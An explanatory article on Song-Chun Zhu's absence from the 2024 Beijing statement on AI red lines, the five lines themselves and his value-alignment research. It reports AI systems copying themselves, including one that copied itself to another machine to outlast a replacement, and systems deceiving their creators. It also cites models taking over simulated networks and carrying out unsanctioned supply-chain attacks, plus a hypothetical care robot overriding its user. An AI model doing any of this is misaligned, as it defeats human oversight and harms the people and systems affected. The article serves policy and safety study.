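# Song-Chun Zhu and the 2024 Beijing statement on AI red lines

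## What the Beijing statement says, and who signed it

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and signed a statement on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It lists five "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the series of meetings that produced the statement, publishes the names of 24 signatories. Song-Chun Zhu (Zhu Songchun, 朱松纯), who heads an institute in Beijing that openly aims to build AI as versatile as a human being, is not among them.

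According to *‘I have to do it’* (Thao and Ngo, 2025), Zhu comes from Ezhou in Hubei province, where his father kept a small grocery store. He took a doctorate at Harvard under the mathematician David Mumford and became known for his work at the University of California, Los Angeles, in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In 2020 he returned to China and joined Peking University to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US*. He also became founding director of the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes BIGAI as a state-backed project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the open range of tasks that people can. Zhu wants China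 to try several approaches to AGI, not only the large language models (systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next) that American companies favour.

IDAIS began in October 2023, a few months before the Beijing statement, when four scientists convened its first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, supports the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS. The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026.

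| Meeting | Dates | Main subject of the statement | Zhu among the signatories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance | No |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines | No |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | No |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Deception and loss of human control | No |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Not established |

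### Two days in Beijing

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the non-profit FAR.AI, hosted the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Zhu leads a different Beijing research institute, BIGAI. The two are easy to confuse because their English names are nearly the same, and because Zhu and BAAI's chairman, the computer scientist Huang Tiejun, both hold posts at Peking University. BAAI's founding chairman, its chairman and its director all signed the statement. No signatory gives BIGAI as an affiliation.

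On the first day, at the Aman Summer Palace, the scientists shared their safety research and discussed how governments might regulate AI. The consensus statement came out of that discussion. On the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, among them Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own report, describes the officials as enthusiastic.

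The organisers name no official, and supportive remarks at a private meeting do not commit any ministry to anything. The Financial Times, in *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, more cautiously took the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. The timing was favourable, since Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November to start a dialogue on AI safety, and China had joined 27 other countries that same month in broad commitments at the British government's AI safety summit.

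### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes its list of red lines as non-exhaustive, and the signatories promise to build on it at later meetings. Each red line is only a sentence or two long, so its meaning depends a good deal on single words.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** The first red line forbids any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and the creation of new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a system that trained its own successor unaided would cross the line, as would one that copied its files to a rented server. The signatories do not specify whose approval is needed or how detailed it has to be. It is unclear, for example, whether a company that approves a month of automated AI research in advance has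 approved each improvement that results. "Assistance" is stricter, since it seems to require that people take part in the work as well as permit it. Depending on how strictly the phrase is read, it could rule out much of automated AI research or require only a single signature at the start.

**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The scope of this rule depends largely on the word "unduly". An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, would need accounts, passwords and a budget to run a company's advertising, and each of these gives it some power. The signatories offer no measure for distinguishing ordinary power from undue power. They also write only about the system's own power, so a person who used an obedient AI system to seize control of a company or a state would not breach this line.

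The red line on power seeking forbids conduct, while those on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability. The organisers omit this distinction in their press report, which describes prohibiting systems that "can" do all these things. The difference matters to anyone who has to show compliance. An AI system with good values might satisfy the line on power seeking because it would never seek power, but it could still breach the line on cyberattacks merely by being capable of one.

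**Assisting weapon development.** No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". A second clause covers violations of the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The Beijing text gives no baseline for "substantially". In a declaration two years later, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories in London compare people who have AI help with people who have only the internet, and report that AI systems already give a substantial advantage in writing virology protocols. By that measure, some systems are at least close to the red line. "Design" also does not cover production, and the two conventions do not cover nuclear weapons. Read literally, the Beijing text would therefore allow an AI system to help someone enrich uranium, which its signatories can hardly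 have intended.

**Cyberattacks.** This line concerns systems able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". "Equivalent harm" presumably includes forcing a hospital to close its emergency ward. The word "autonomously" narrows the line a great deal, because it may exclude attacks in which a person chooses the target and an AI system does the skilled work. Events have tested this line more than any other. In the London declaration, the signatories write that some leading AI systems can now execute operations that used to take specialists weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. That is most of the ability that the Beijing signatories in 2024 wanted no system to have. The London declaration instead proposes ways of living with such systems, including tests before release, delays where the tests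 justify them, early access for network defenders, and identity checks on users.

**Deception.** The last line covers systems that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able they are to cross one of the other four. This is narrower than the title suggests, because a system that lied to its users about something else, or fooled its testers only now and then, would not breach it. Its purpose is to protect the other lines, since regulators can only enforce a limit on a system's abilities if their tests reveal those abilities. Breaches would be hard to detect, because a system that misled its testers every time would look to them exactly like a safe one. In Shanghai in 2025, IDAIS devoted a whole statement to deception.

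### Enforcement, and the case for fixed limits

To enforce the red lines, the signatories propose that each government first register AI models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or ability, so that officials know which advanced systems exist in their country and can stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would then adopt matching requirements. Access to world markets would depend on an international audit of whether a country's rules meet the common standard. The signatories also want multilateral institutions with their own enforcement powers, which would ensure that everyone benefits from AI.

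Market access is the part that could force countries to comply, and also the part that needs the most agreement. It works only if the largest markets apply it to each other as well as to small countries, and in 2024 that meant the United States and China accepting an outside audit of their AI laws. The text contains no threshold, names no auditor, sets no date and does not bind its signatories. Zhang Peng of the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, both signed it, but AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, pointed out that their signatures did not commit either company to any concrete safety measure.

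The signatories also put the burden of proof on developers, who should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". These standards are very unequal. An evaluation shows only that the testers did not manage to bring out a forbidden ability, while a proof would show that the ability is absent. Strictly speaking, a ban on abilities needs something closer to a proof. The signatories do ask for investment in better testing, including "red teaming", in which testers act as attackers and try to provoke the behaviour they fear.

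The statement's other demand is that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman and a signatory, argued publicly later that month for 10 or 15 per cent, less than half the share in the statement. Zhang also pointed out that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 per cent of their research costs on safety. Ya-Qin Zhang, a co-founder of IDAIS, has also publicly called for a minimum below one third. It seems fair to read the statement's figure as a starting point for negotiation.

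Six months later, the series returned to enforcement in Venice. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) proposes emergency agreements between states, fuller safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways of verifying what developers and states claim about their systems. The verification research would address a gap in the Beijing plan, which relies on an audit without explaining how the auditors would know that they were seeing everything.

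The signatories want fixed red lines partly because they think unsafe AI could bring catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction, within the lifetime of people now alive. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but nobody could learn from an accident of that kind, so the signatories want working tests for each red line before there is any meaningful risk of a system crossing it. If regulators instead weighed each system's risks against its benefits, they would be dealing with a developer who usually knows most about the system and has the most to gain from a favourable answer. A line that everyone has fixed in advance is harder for the developer to argue away just before a product launch.

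Xue Lan, a Tsinghua governance scholar who signed, gave what may be the best political argument for the red lines in an interview the same month. Xue argued that countries disagree on most questions about AI, but no government wants to lose control of it, so they might agree on minimum rules to prevent that. Xue compared such rules to those for civil aviation, which are global because all countries' aircraft share the same sky, and would leave the ordinary social risks of AI to each country. If Xue is right, the shortness of the list is a strength, because rivals can sign five prohibitions without first agreeing on what a good AI system would be like.

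The signatories write that cooperation between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the depths of the Cold War, and that humanity has to do something similar again. The precedent is real. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn together about nuclear weapons, and Gardels's account of the Venice meeting in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* opens with their appeal. The comparison is a good argument for talking, since scientists from rival states can often discuss a shared danger before their governments are ready to. It is a weaker argument that the limits will be enforceable. A nuclear test shakes the ground and a missile silo shows up in satellite photographs, but a forbidden ability in an AI model is invisible until someone draws it out, and anyone who has the model's files can copy them.

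### The signatures, and the evidence on Zhu

Thirteen of the 24 signatories come from China. They are Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua; Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Yang Yaodong of Peking University; the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying; Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance and Tian Tian of RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian. The other eleven are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Robert Trager, Dawn Song, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Toby Ord, Kwok-Yan Lam of Singapore, and two of the organisers, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave.

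Concordia AI counted 24 signatories at the time. FAR.AI's version of the IDAIS page, which shows under each person's name the statements they signed, also has the Beijing label under Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum, which would make 25. McGurk has the Oxford label too but is missing from the separate list of Oxford signatories, so the most likely explanation is loose labelling of the organisers' own staff. Zhu is not a signatory in either version.

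Zhu is also missing from the Oxford, Venice and Shanghai lists. The Zhu on the Shanghai list is Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun. It is unclear whether Song-Chun Zhu signed the London statement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang and Russell as signatories and mentions numerous other researchers who signed, without naming them.

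Not everyone who took part in these meetings signed the resulting statements. More than 20 scientists and governance experts took part at Ditchley Park, but only some signed the joint statement, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). In Beijing, Kai-Fu Lee met the scientists on the second day but is not among the signatories. Zhu could in principle have done the same, or have come for the first day and declined to sign.

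There is no positive sign that Zhu took part or signed, though. The organisers' report, the Financial Times article and Concordia AI's summary all name people who did, but not Zhu. *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (Gu, 2025), a Chinese report from the following year, also discusses the Beijing statement and names Hinton, Yao, Russell and Bengio, but not Zhu. None of these accounts gives a full list of who was present, and journalists tend to pick out the most famous names, so Zhu's absence from them is only weak evidence that he stayed away. If he did, the accounts don't show why. He may not have been invited, may have been busy, or may have objected to the text.

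The signatory closest to Zhu is Yang Yaodong, an assistant professor who runs a research group on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Zhu is the institute's dean, according to BIGAI's *AI gets a mind of its own*. Their tie may be closer than their job titles suggest, since CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI as working as one operation with the AI research centres at Peking and Tsinghua universities. Yang signed again in Venice, and Zhu has probably heard of the red lines. But Yang signed as an individual scientist, so the signature doesn't establish that Zhu supports them.

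## Zhu's position: build values into the machine

While the signatories of the Beijing statement want to limit what AI systems can do, Zhu is more interested in the goals those systems have. He argues that a machine with general intelligence must have values of its own, and that its makers must align those values with human ones. *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, an essay from his years at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he moved back to China, already has a chapter on morality and on how agents obtain and share values. His 2025 book is *为机器立心*, roughly "Giving Machines a Heart". The Chinese word *xin* (心) means both heart and mind, and the title echoes the eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai, who wanted scholars to give heaven and earth a heart.

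### What Zhu counts as AGI

In an interview with the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, summarised in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu said that most people use the term AGI to raise money and attract attention. He gave his own strict definition, with three criteria, in an interview with Tencent Technology in July 2026. An AGI can handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones its designers never planned for. It sets its own tasks, forming goals and adjusting its plans as it gets feedback. Its conduct comes from internal values, so that it knows why it is acting and what it should and should not do. Zhu adds that those values must agree with human values and social norms.

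In *Song-Chun Zhu*, the journalist Yuan Yuan (2025) reports that Zhu uses an everyday phrase for the second mark, 眼里有活儿, which CSET translates as "seeing what needs to be done". Chinese speakers say it of a good worker or guest who helps without being asked.

Most definitions of AGI concern ability alone. Zhu's also requires good values, so a machine that could do everything a person can but had harmful aims would not count as AGI. This is a choice of terminology and would not make such a machine any safer. Zhu doesn't always use this definition. In his essay for the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, which China Military Online reprinted in October 2026 as *以中国之思想，创世界之科技*, he defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses people at any cognitive task. He mentions values in the next sentence, as part of the field's ultimate goal.

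### Cognitive architecture, capabilities and values

Zhu describes any agent, human or artificial, with a framework he calls CUV. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. U is the agent's capabilities, such as perception, language, movement and learning. V is its value system, which selects goals and directs its behaviour. In Zhu's view, general intelligence needs all three to develop together.

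Suppose a household robot is laying the table when a baby starts to cry on the kitchen floor, next to a broken glass. The robot has no instructions about babies. Its cognitive architecture (C) combines the sound, the glass and the baby into one picture, including a prediction that the baby may reach for a shard. Its value system (V) ranks the possible outcomes and puts an unhurt baby far above a finished table. Its capabilities (U) determine what it can do, which might be to lift the baby, sweep up the glass or call a parent. The robot leaves the table and moves the baby, a task it has set for itself, whereas a robot that only followed instructions would keep laying the table.

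If the robot had the same perception and skills but a V that ranked a quiet house highest, it might shut the kitchen door.

The best argument for Zhu's approach is that people who write rules for a machine have to foresee the situations in which the rules will apply. A machine that chooses its own tasks in an open world will keep meeting situations that nobody foresaw, and in those it can only act on its values. A list of prohibitions might stop the robot from hurting the baby, but would not make it help. The main difficulty is that whether the machine behaves well then depends on V. CUV gives researchers a vocabulary for describing an agent's values, but no way to find out whether a particular agent has the right ones.

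The meaning of U also varies between sources. In the Tencent interview, it means perception and movement. In the People's Daily essay, it stands for "utility" and covers both scientific models and ethical norms, while V covers value judgements, from one person's to all humanity's. Under the essay's definitions, an agent's knowledge of a moral rule belongs to U, and only its commitment to the rule belongs to V. This distinction is useful for safety because an AI system can describe a rule perfectly and still break it.

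CUV also explains why Zhu doubts that developers can reach AGI by enlarging large language models. He told Tencent Technology that an agent's architecture limits what it can become, and that more data will not take an animal beyond the limits of its own kind of mind. He compares the approach to that of a student who gets many exam papers in advance but never learns to think. His book likens a large language model to a brain in a vat that can talk but whose words have no real connection to the world.

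### The Tong Test

If values are part of intelligence, a test of intelligence has to measure them. Zhu and nine colleagues published such a test in the journal *Engineering* in 2023, under the title *The Tong Test: Evaluating artificial general intelligence through dynamic embodied physical and social interactions*. "Embodied" means that the agent has a real or simulated body and has to act with it. According to Yuan Yuan, the designers were inspired by the tests psychologists use to follow infants' development, and they grade an agent on two scales, one for capabilities and one for values. The crying baby scene suits this test because a tester can see both whether the agent understands what is happening and what it chooses to do about it.

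*TongSIM* (2025) gives an idea of what testing in a simulated home involves. Its researchers took multimodal models, which are large language models that also handle images, and put them in charge of an agent in a three-dimensional virtual house. At each step the model receives pictures from several angles and a list of the objects present, with their names, colours and positions. It reasons about what to do, acts, and repeats the cycle until it finishes or runs out of time. The researchers used eight kinds of task:

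- counting objects and choosing a gift;
- building with blocks, solving puzzles and working out what buttons do;
- laying a table, tidying a room and packing luggage.

The researchers prompted the models but did not retrain them, so that the scores would reflect abilities the models already had. The eight tasks mostly test capability. Choosing a gift comes closer to testing values because it depends on guessing what someone else would like, but none of the tasks seems to let the agent gain anything by harming or misleading a person.

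In the January 2025 interview, Yuan Yuan summarizes Zhu's test as one that "offers proactive solutions for addressing AI safety and governance challenges", but the interview does not explain how. Zhu may have in mind that regulators could require a passing grade on values before a company releases an agent, which would at least give them something to measure. Such a grade would be useful only to the extent that an agent's conduct in the test predicts its conduct elsewhere. One agent might comfort a baby because it gives weight to the baby's welfare, and another because its training rewarded whatever testers like to see. Both would get the same grade, but they might behave very differently when nobody was grading them.

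### The experiment with robot scouts

The main experiment behind Zhu's idea of value alignment appeared in *Science Robotics* in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, with Zhu as the last of nine authors. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao et al., 2022) starts from the observation that team members have to both listen and speak. A robot that does either badly can spoil the team's work, because its values and those of its human partners become misaligned.

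The researchers designed a game, "scout exploration", in which a person works with a team of robot scouts. The task has several goals, and only the person knows their relative importance.

One can picture the person's values as a list of weights, one for each goal. If the scouts knew the weights, choosing the best plan would be a standard problem for a planner that sees only part of its surroundings (a "partially observable Markov decision process"). The hard part is estimating the weights from a small amount of feedback. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes how the scouts do this. In each round, they propose a plan with an explanation that shows their current estimate of the person's values. The person responds, and the scouts revise their estimate and plan, then send a new proposal and explanation.

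The scouts also assume that the person is trying to teach them. Suppose the person rejects a fast route in favor of a slower one that covers more ground. An ordinary learning program would infer only that the slow route scored higher. A program that assumes it is being taught can also infer that the person probably chose that response because it was informative, so thoroughness may matter much more than speed. The scouts learn both from what people's actions imply about their values and from what people deliberately communicate through feedback. They also model the person's state of mind to predict which explanation will help most.

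Luyao Yuan and colleagues concluded from psychological experiments on the main parts of this system that people and robots can come to understand each other in real time during a complex shared task. According to BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), Zhu considered the two-way exchange and the speed both the hardest part of the problem and the main contribution.

The result is real, and the method is clearly attractive for safety, since a person who can see a robot's estimate of their values can correct it before the robot acts. But the conditions were favorable. The person wanted to teach, the scouts had no reason to hide anything, and "values" meant the relative importance of goals within a game. The scouts also had no values of their own. They worked out what the user wanted and planned accordingly, whereas the agent in Zhu's definition of AGI acts on its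 own internal values. Such an agent might understand a person's wishes perfectly and still prefer something else, a possibility the 2022 experiment did not test.

### Tongtong

Since then Zhu's group has concentrated on building an agent with a built-in value system. Its prototype is Tongtong (通通), a simulated child whom BIGAI presents as the world's first general-purpose agent. Zhu writes in People's Daily that over nearly two years and three versions, the researchers moved Tongtong from a small room to a family of six, then to a kindergarten and finally to a whole simulated town. As its surroundings grew, Tongtong went from acting only on its own values to understanding other people's, and eventually formed collective ones. Zhu describes this as a progression from "I" to "we". He concludes that communication, mutual trust, contracts and community-building make a society cooperate.

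Zhu hopes that good values can grow in a machine through social life, much as they do in a child. In BIGAI's article on his work, he adds that Chinese thinking about the heart is essential for guiding AGI towards conduct that benefits people. The essay makes the same point with a phrase from the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming about bringing out an innate knowledge of the good. Tongtong has no such innate knowledge beyond what its designers supply. They also build the town and decide what counts as progress in it, so Tongtong's move from "I" to "we" is weak evidence about how a more capable agent would behave among people who had not planned its upbringing.

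In a speech on 27 June 2026, Zhu said Tongtong had the intelligence of a five- or six-year-old child. But Tencent Technology's introduction to the July interview limits that comparison to some of Tongtong's abilities and attributes it to the team's own assessment.

The group has scaled the method up. Zhu said in the June speech that its social simulator models a real urban district at the level of individuals, organisations and society, using data on about a million people. He said it has already helped with traffic and evacuation planning. The group also makes a related system for robots, TongBrain, and agents for particular industries.

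### What Zhu says about AI danger

On 19 July 2026 Zhu spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI industry event, where he had hardly appeared since 2019. In the published text of the speech, *朱松纯两万字演讲* (Zhu, 2026), he described public opinion as swinging between the belief that AI can do anything and the belief that it will wipe people out. He said that AI had not yet reached large-scale use in industry and that much of its real shock to society came from media promotion and hype.

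Zhu addresses catastrophe most directly in a passage on marketing. He accuses the industry of selling investors the idea that large language models are AGI or close to it, and that AGI will emerge with enough data and computing power. He groups these claims with warnings of human extinction, which he calls the "human crisis narrative" (人类危机叙事). He says these warnings have led to summits in Britain, San Francisco, Seoul and Paris, to new research institutes, and to open letters in which scientists called for a pause in developing large models. Bengio and Russell, two of the four founders of IDAIS, signed the best-known of those letters in 2023.

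Looking back, Zhu sees this alarm as, to a considerable degree, a marketing strategy of some AI start-ups. In his view, the more powerful and dangerous a company makes its technology sound, the more easily it attracts capital and defends a high valuation. His example is the American company Anthropic. By his account, it withheld its Mythos 5 model from the public as too dangerous, which gave it an air of scarcity, and then set out to sell shares at a trillion-dollar valuation. He says people in the industry call this "Oppenheimer-style marketing".

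Zhu argues that the logic of capital lies behind exaggerating AI's dangers to the point of human extinction, but he adds that he is not saying AI safety and regulation are unimportant.

The argument is about motives, which can't settle whether a warning is true, because a company may profit from an accurate warning as well as a false one. The passage gives no technical reason to think that people could keep control of a system much more capable than themselves. Zhu's speech also includes a counterexample. He recalls that in June 2026 the US government, citing national security, made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cutting off foreign customers does not obviously help a company sell its products. Zhu takes the order as proof that advanced AI has become a strategic resource under state control, and that other countries need their own.

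Zhu does worry about AI, but mainly about its effects on work, education and the meaning of life. In the June speech, three weeks before Shanghai, he warned that agents could replace both factory and office workers, that standardised jobs would disappear faster and faster, and that universities were losing their students' attention as old department stores had lost their customers. This is hard to reconcile with his blaming the media for so much of AI's social shock, unless hype explains today's anxiety and capable agents will bring the real disruption later. He also asked how people can remain masters of their own lives as general-purpose agents improve, and how people and AI can trust each other. These questions seem to be the closest he comes to discussing loss of control. He answers that people should cultivate moral judgement, social understanding and a sense of purpose, which he expects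 to become their main advantage over machines.

### Narrative, rules and policy

Zhu's distrust of talk about AI danger is part of a wider complaint about who sets the terms of the debate. In January 2025 he told Yuan Yuan that the AGI race was a struggle for control of the narrative even more than a technological competition. In his account, an American narrative presents data, computing power and chips as barriers no other country can cross, so investors elsewhere lose confidence, money flows to the United States, and the American lead grows. He wants China to develop its own theory of AI and its own approach to governance, with social simulators to try out policies that nobody could test on a real population.

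By October 2026 he had extended the complaint to international rules. In the People's Daily essay, he argues that disputes over who writes the rules for AI, how to regulate it and whose values it should embody all come down to coordination between different value systems. He accuses "some countries", without naming them, of using unilateral rules to monopolise technical standards, forcing the rest to accept rules made by a few states. He proposes building respect for each country's digital sovereignty and local values into the basic architecture of AI, giving developing countries a say in governance, and doing joint research with countries that have less technology of their own.

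This position addresses who should make the rules but leaves open what they should forbid. It also complicates Zhu's definition of AGI, which requires an agent to fit "human values". If each country builds its own values into its machines, an agent could be well aligned in one country and badly aligned in another, and Zhu does not explain which country's values would prevail when they conflict.

Zhu has had an official channel for policy proposals since 2023, when he joined the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body. He proposed there that China treat AI with the same strategic urgency as a nuclear weapons programme, but he does not appear to have made a public proposal there on AI safety. His nuclear comparison is about a nation mobilising to build something, while the Beijing signatories cite the nuclear age as an example of rivals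 cooperating to avoid disaster.

Zhu does not appear to have commented publicly on the five red lines, on IDAIS, or on a binding international agreement to limit AI. However, he says in the People's Daily essay that the research platforms and projects he has helped set up since his return in 2020 include one on AI safety and governance.

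## Where Zhu and the signatories differ

Zhu and the signatories of the Beijing statement do not appear to have debated it, at least in public. The comparison below is therefore the author's own. It relies on Zhu's general views because he seems to have said nothing about the statement itself, and he might not accept all of the comparison.

### Can language models reach the red lines?

In July 2026 Zhu told Tencent Technology that language models mostly capture statistical associations within language, and that people mistake a high test score or successful tool use for general intelligence. He believes that to work reliably in an open environment, a system also needs a stable picture of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, and its own goals and values. In early 2024 he compared the gap between language models and AGI to the gap between climbing Everest and exploring the moon.

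None of the red lines requires AGI, though. Each concerns a particular act or ability, and a system can have that ability while lacking most of what Zhu requires of a general intelligence. A computer worm is an ordinary program that copies itself from machine to machine without understanding anything. An AI system that could copy itself but could not lay a table or set itself a task would fail Zhu's definition and might still breach the first red line. Language models could be dangerous without leading to AGI, just as Zhu says they can be useful in industry without leading to it.

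The best-known evidence on copying comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion. They connected each model to software that let it plan, run commands and read the results, told it to replicate itself on the same machine, and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success only if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten. Neither refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model while trying to clear a suspected conflict between programs.

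Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) extended the test to 32 models from American, Chinese, French and Emirati developers. This time the copy had to run on a second virtual machine. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded seven times each, and a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. Success rose with general ability (the correlation with scores on a public benchmark was about 0.69), so newer models would probably do better.

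The obvious objection is that the set-up made copying easy. The researchers told the systems to copy themselves, gave them the credentials for the second machine, and kept each model's files in the system's own folder. They chose models whose files anyone can download. A leading commercial model would have to get its files out of a guarded data centre and find a powerful computer to run them on, probably with security staff looking for it. The experiments did not test any of that. An instruction to replicate also looks a lot like the "explicit human approval" that the red line allows.

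However, the red line forbids an ability, and a system that can carry out every step of copying itself when told to already has most of that ability. Anyone who downloads the model can give the instruction. In another scenario, Pan and colleagues told a Qwen system that a new version would replace it, and asked it to keep its processes running through the upgrade. It copied itself to another machine, although nobody had explicitly asked for a copy. But the request did nudge the system toward copying itself, and the researchers describe a successful run without giving a success rate.

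Some systems seem to have crossed a weak version of the line by 2024, in tests where nobody was trying to stop them. A more decisive test would use current models, give no instruction to copy, make the system obtain its own access, and have defenders watching. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, already includes a simplified form of self-replication among the tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

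The evidence on deception bears more directly on Zhu's view of language models. He told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that social intelligence, which includes working out other people's intentions and reading between the lines, is the last barrier to AGI, and that every language model fails completely at it. A year earlier, the scientists who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai had written, citing several case studies, that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". As Concordia AI's *Special Edition* pointed out, earlier IDAIS statements had treated such risks as largely in the future. A system that deceives its developers must have at least some working model of what they expect, so it is hard to see how it could completely lack social intelligence.

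Still, the Beijing red line concerns systems that "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators, and examples from some systems do not show consistent deception. Case studies also include only deceptions that somebody noticed. Researchers could measure deception better by giving a model a hidden ability and asking a second team, which does not know what it is, to find it. According to Gu, the signatories go further and infer from the existing evidence that systems more intelligent than people might escape human control. That is a reasonable worry, but it is an extrapolation.

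The strongest evidence concerns cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports a test in a simulated company network. The network had stronger security than the one AISI used in April, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median cost was $168.

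In the test, the models ran with their cyber safeguards off and no defenders to stop them, and a set-up error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. A company with an alert security team would be harder to break into, and the public version of either model should refuse to try. But safeguards restrict who can use an ability without removing it, and the Beijing signatories wanted no system to have this ability at all. According to Tsinghua University, the signatories of the London declaration had already warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. Runs that cost less than $200 make that forecast look plausible. Repeating the test with safeguards on and defenders at work would show how much of the danger applies to real networks.

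Zhu could reply that people chose the target and that a simulated network is a closed world with one clear goal. By his definition of AGI, he would be right. However, he told Tencent Technology that long-term planning is among the problems that still separate demonstrations of AI agents from real work, and taking over a well-secured network requires a good deal of such planning. Zhu's view of AGI and the signatories' view of the danger may both be right.

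### Values inside, limits outside

Flawed values would matter more in the agent Zhu wants to build than in today's chatbots, because his agent sets its own tasks. A care robot might give an old man's safety a little too much weight compared with his freedom. The flaw may never show if the robot acts only on request, but if it looks for things to do, it may lock the front door at dusk, cancel his card game and tell his daughter to stay away while she has a cold.

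Zhu could reply that, by his definition, a robot whose values don't fit human ones is not yet AGI. Its makers might repair it in the way the 2022 scout experiment suggests, by having the man correct its estimate of what he wants before it locks the door. Zhu could add that the red lines would not have helped, since none of them forbids locking a door.

This reply depends on the values holding in situations that nobody trained or tested for. There is little evidence that they would, and most of it comes from language models. The models in Pan and colleagues' first study never refused, which the researchers took as a sign that safety training might not have covered replication at all, although the models may also have had no reason to refuse a harmless-looking request. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than earlier OpenAI models, but AISI reported in September 2026 that it carried out unsanctioned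 supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or suppliers that the target relies on) in simulations more often than they had.

Zhu can fairly say that these systems lack the kind of value system he means, so their failures do not count against it. But his own approach has little track record, because his team's agents have mostly shown their values in worlds that the team designed. In a better test, outsiders would put an agent such as Tongtong in situations its makers had never seen, where it could gain by acting against its values. The testers could then run a second agent with the same abilities but different values. If the first agent kept to its values and the testers could reliably tell the two apart, Zhu would have real support for his claim.

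The AI safety researcher Max Harms wants the opposite design. In an interview with Wiblin, Harms argued that the only safe AGI would have no views about how the world ought to be, defer entirely to its human operators, and willingly let them modify it. Harms's reasons are that philosophers have not settled what is good, and that developers can see very little of what drives a trained system. Operators could correct such a system when it went wrong. But it would serve a would-be dictator as readily as anyone else, whereas an agent with good values of its own might refuse.

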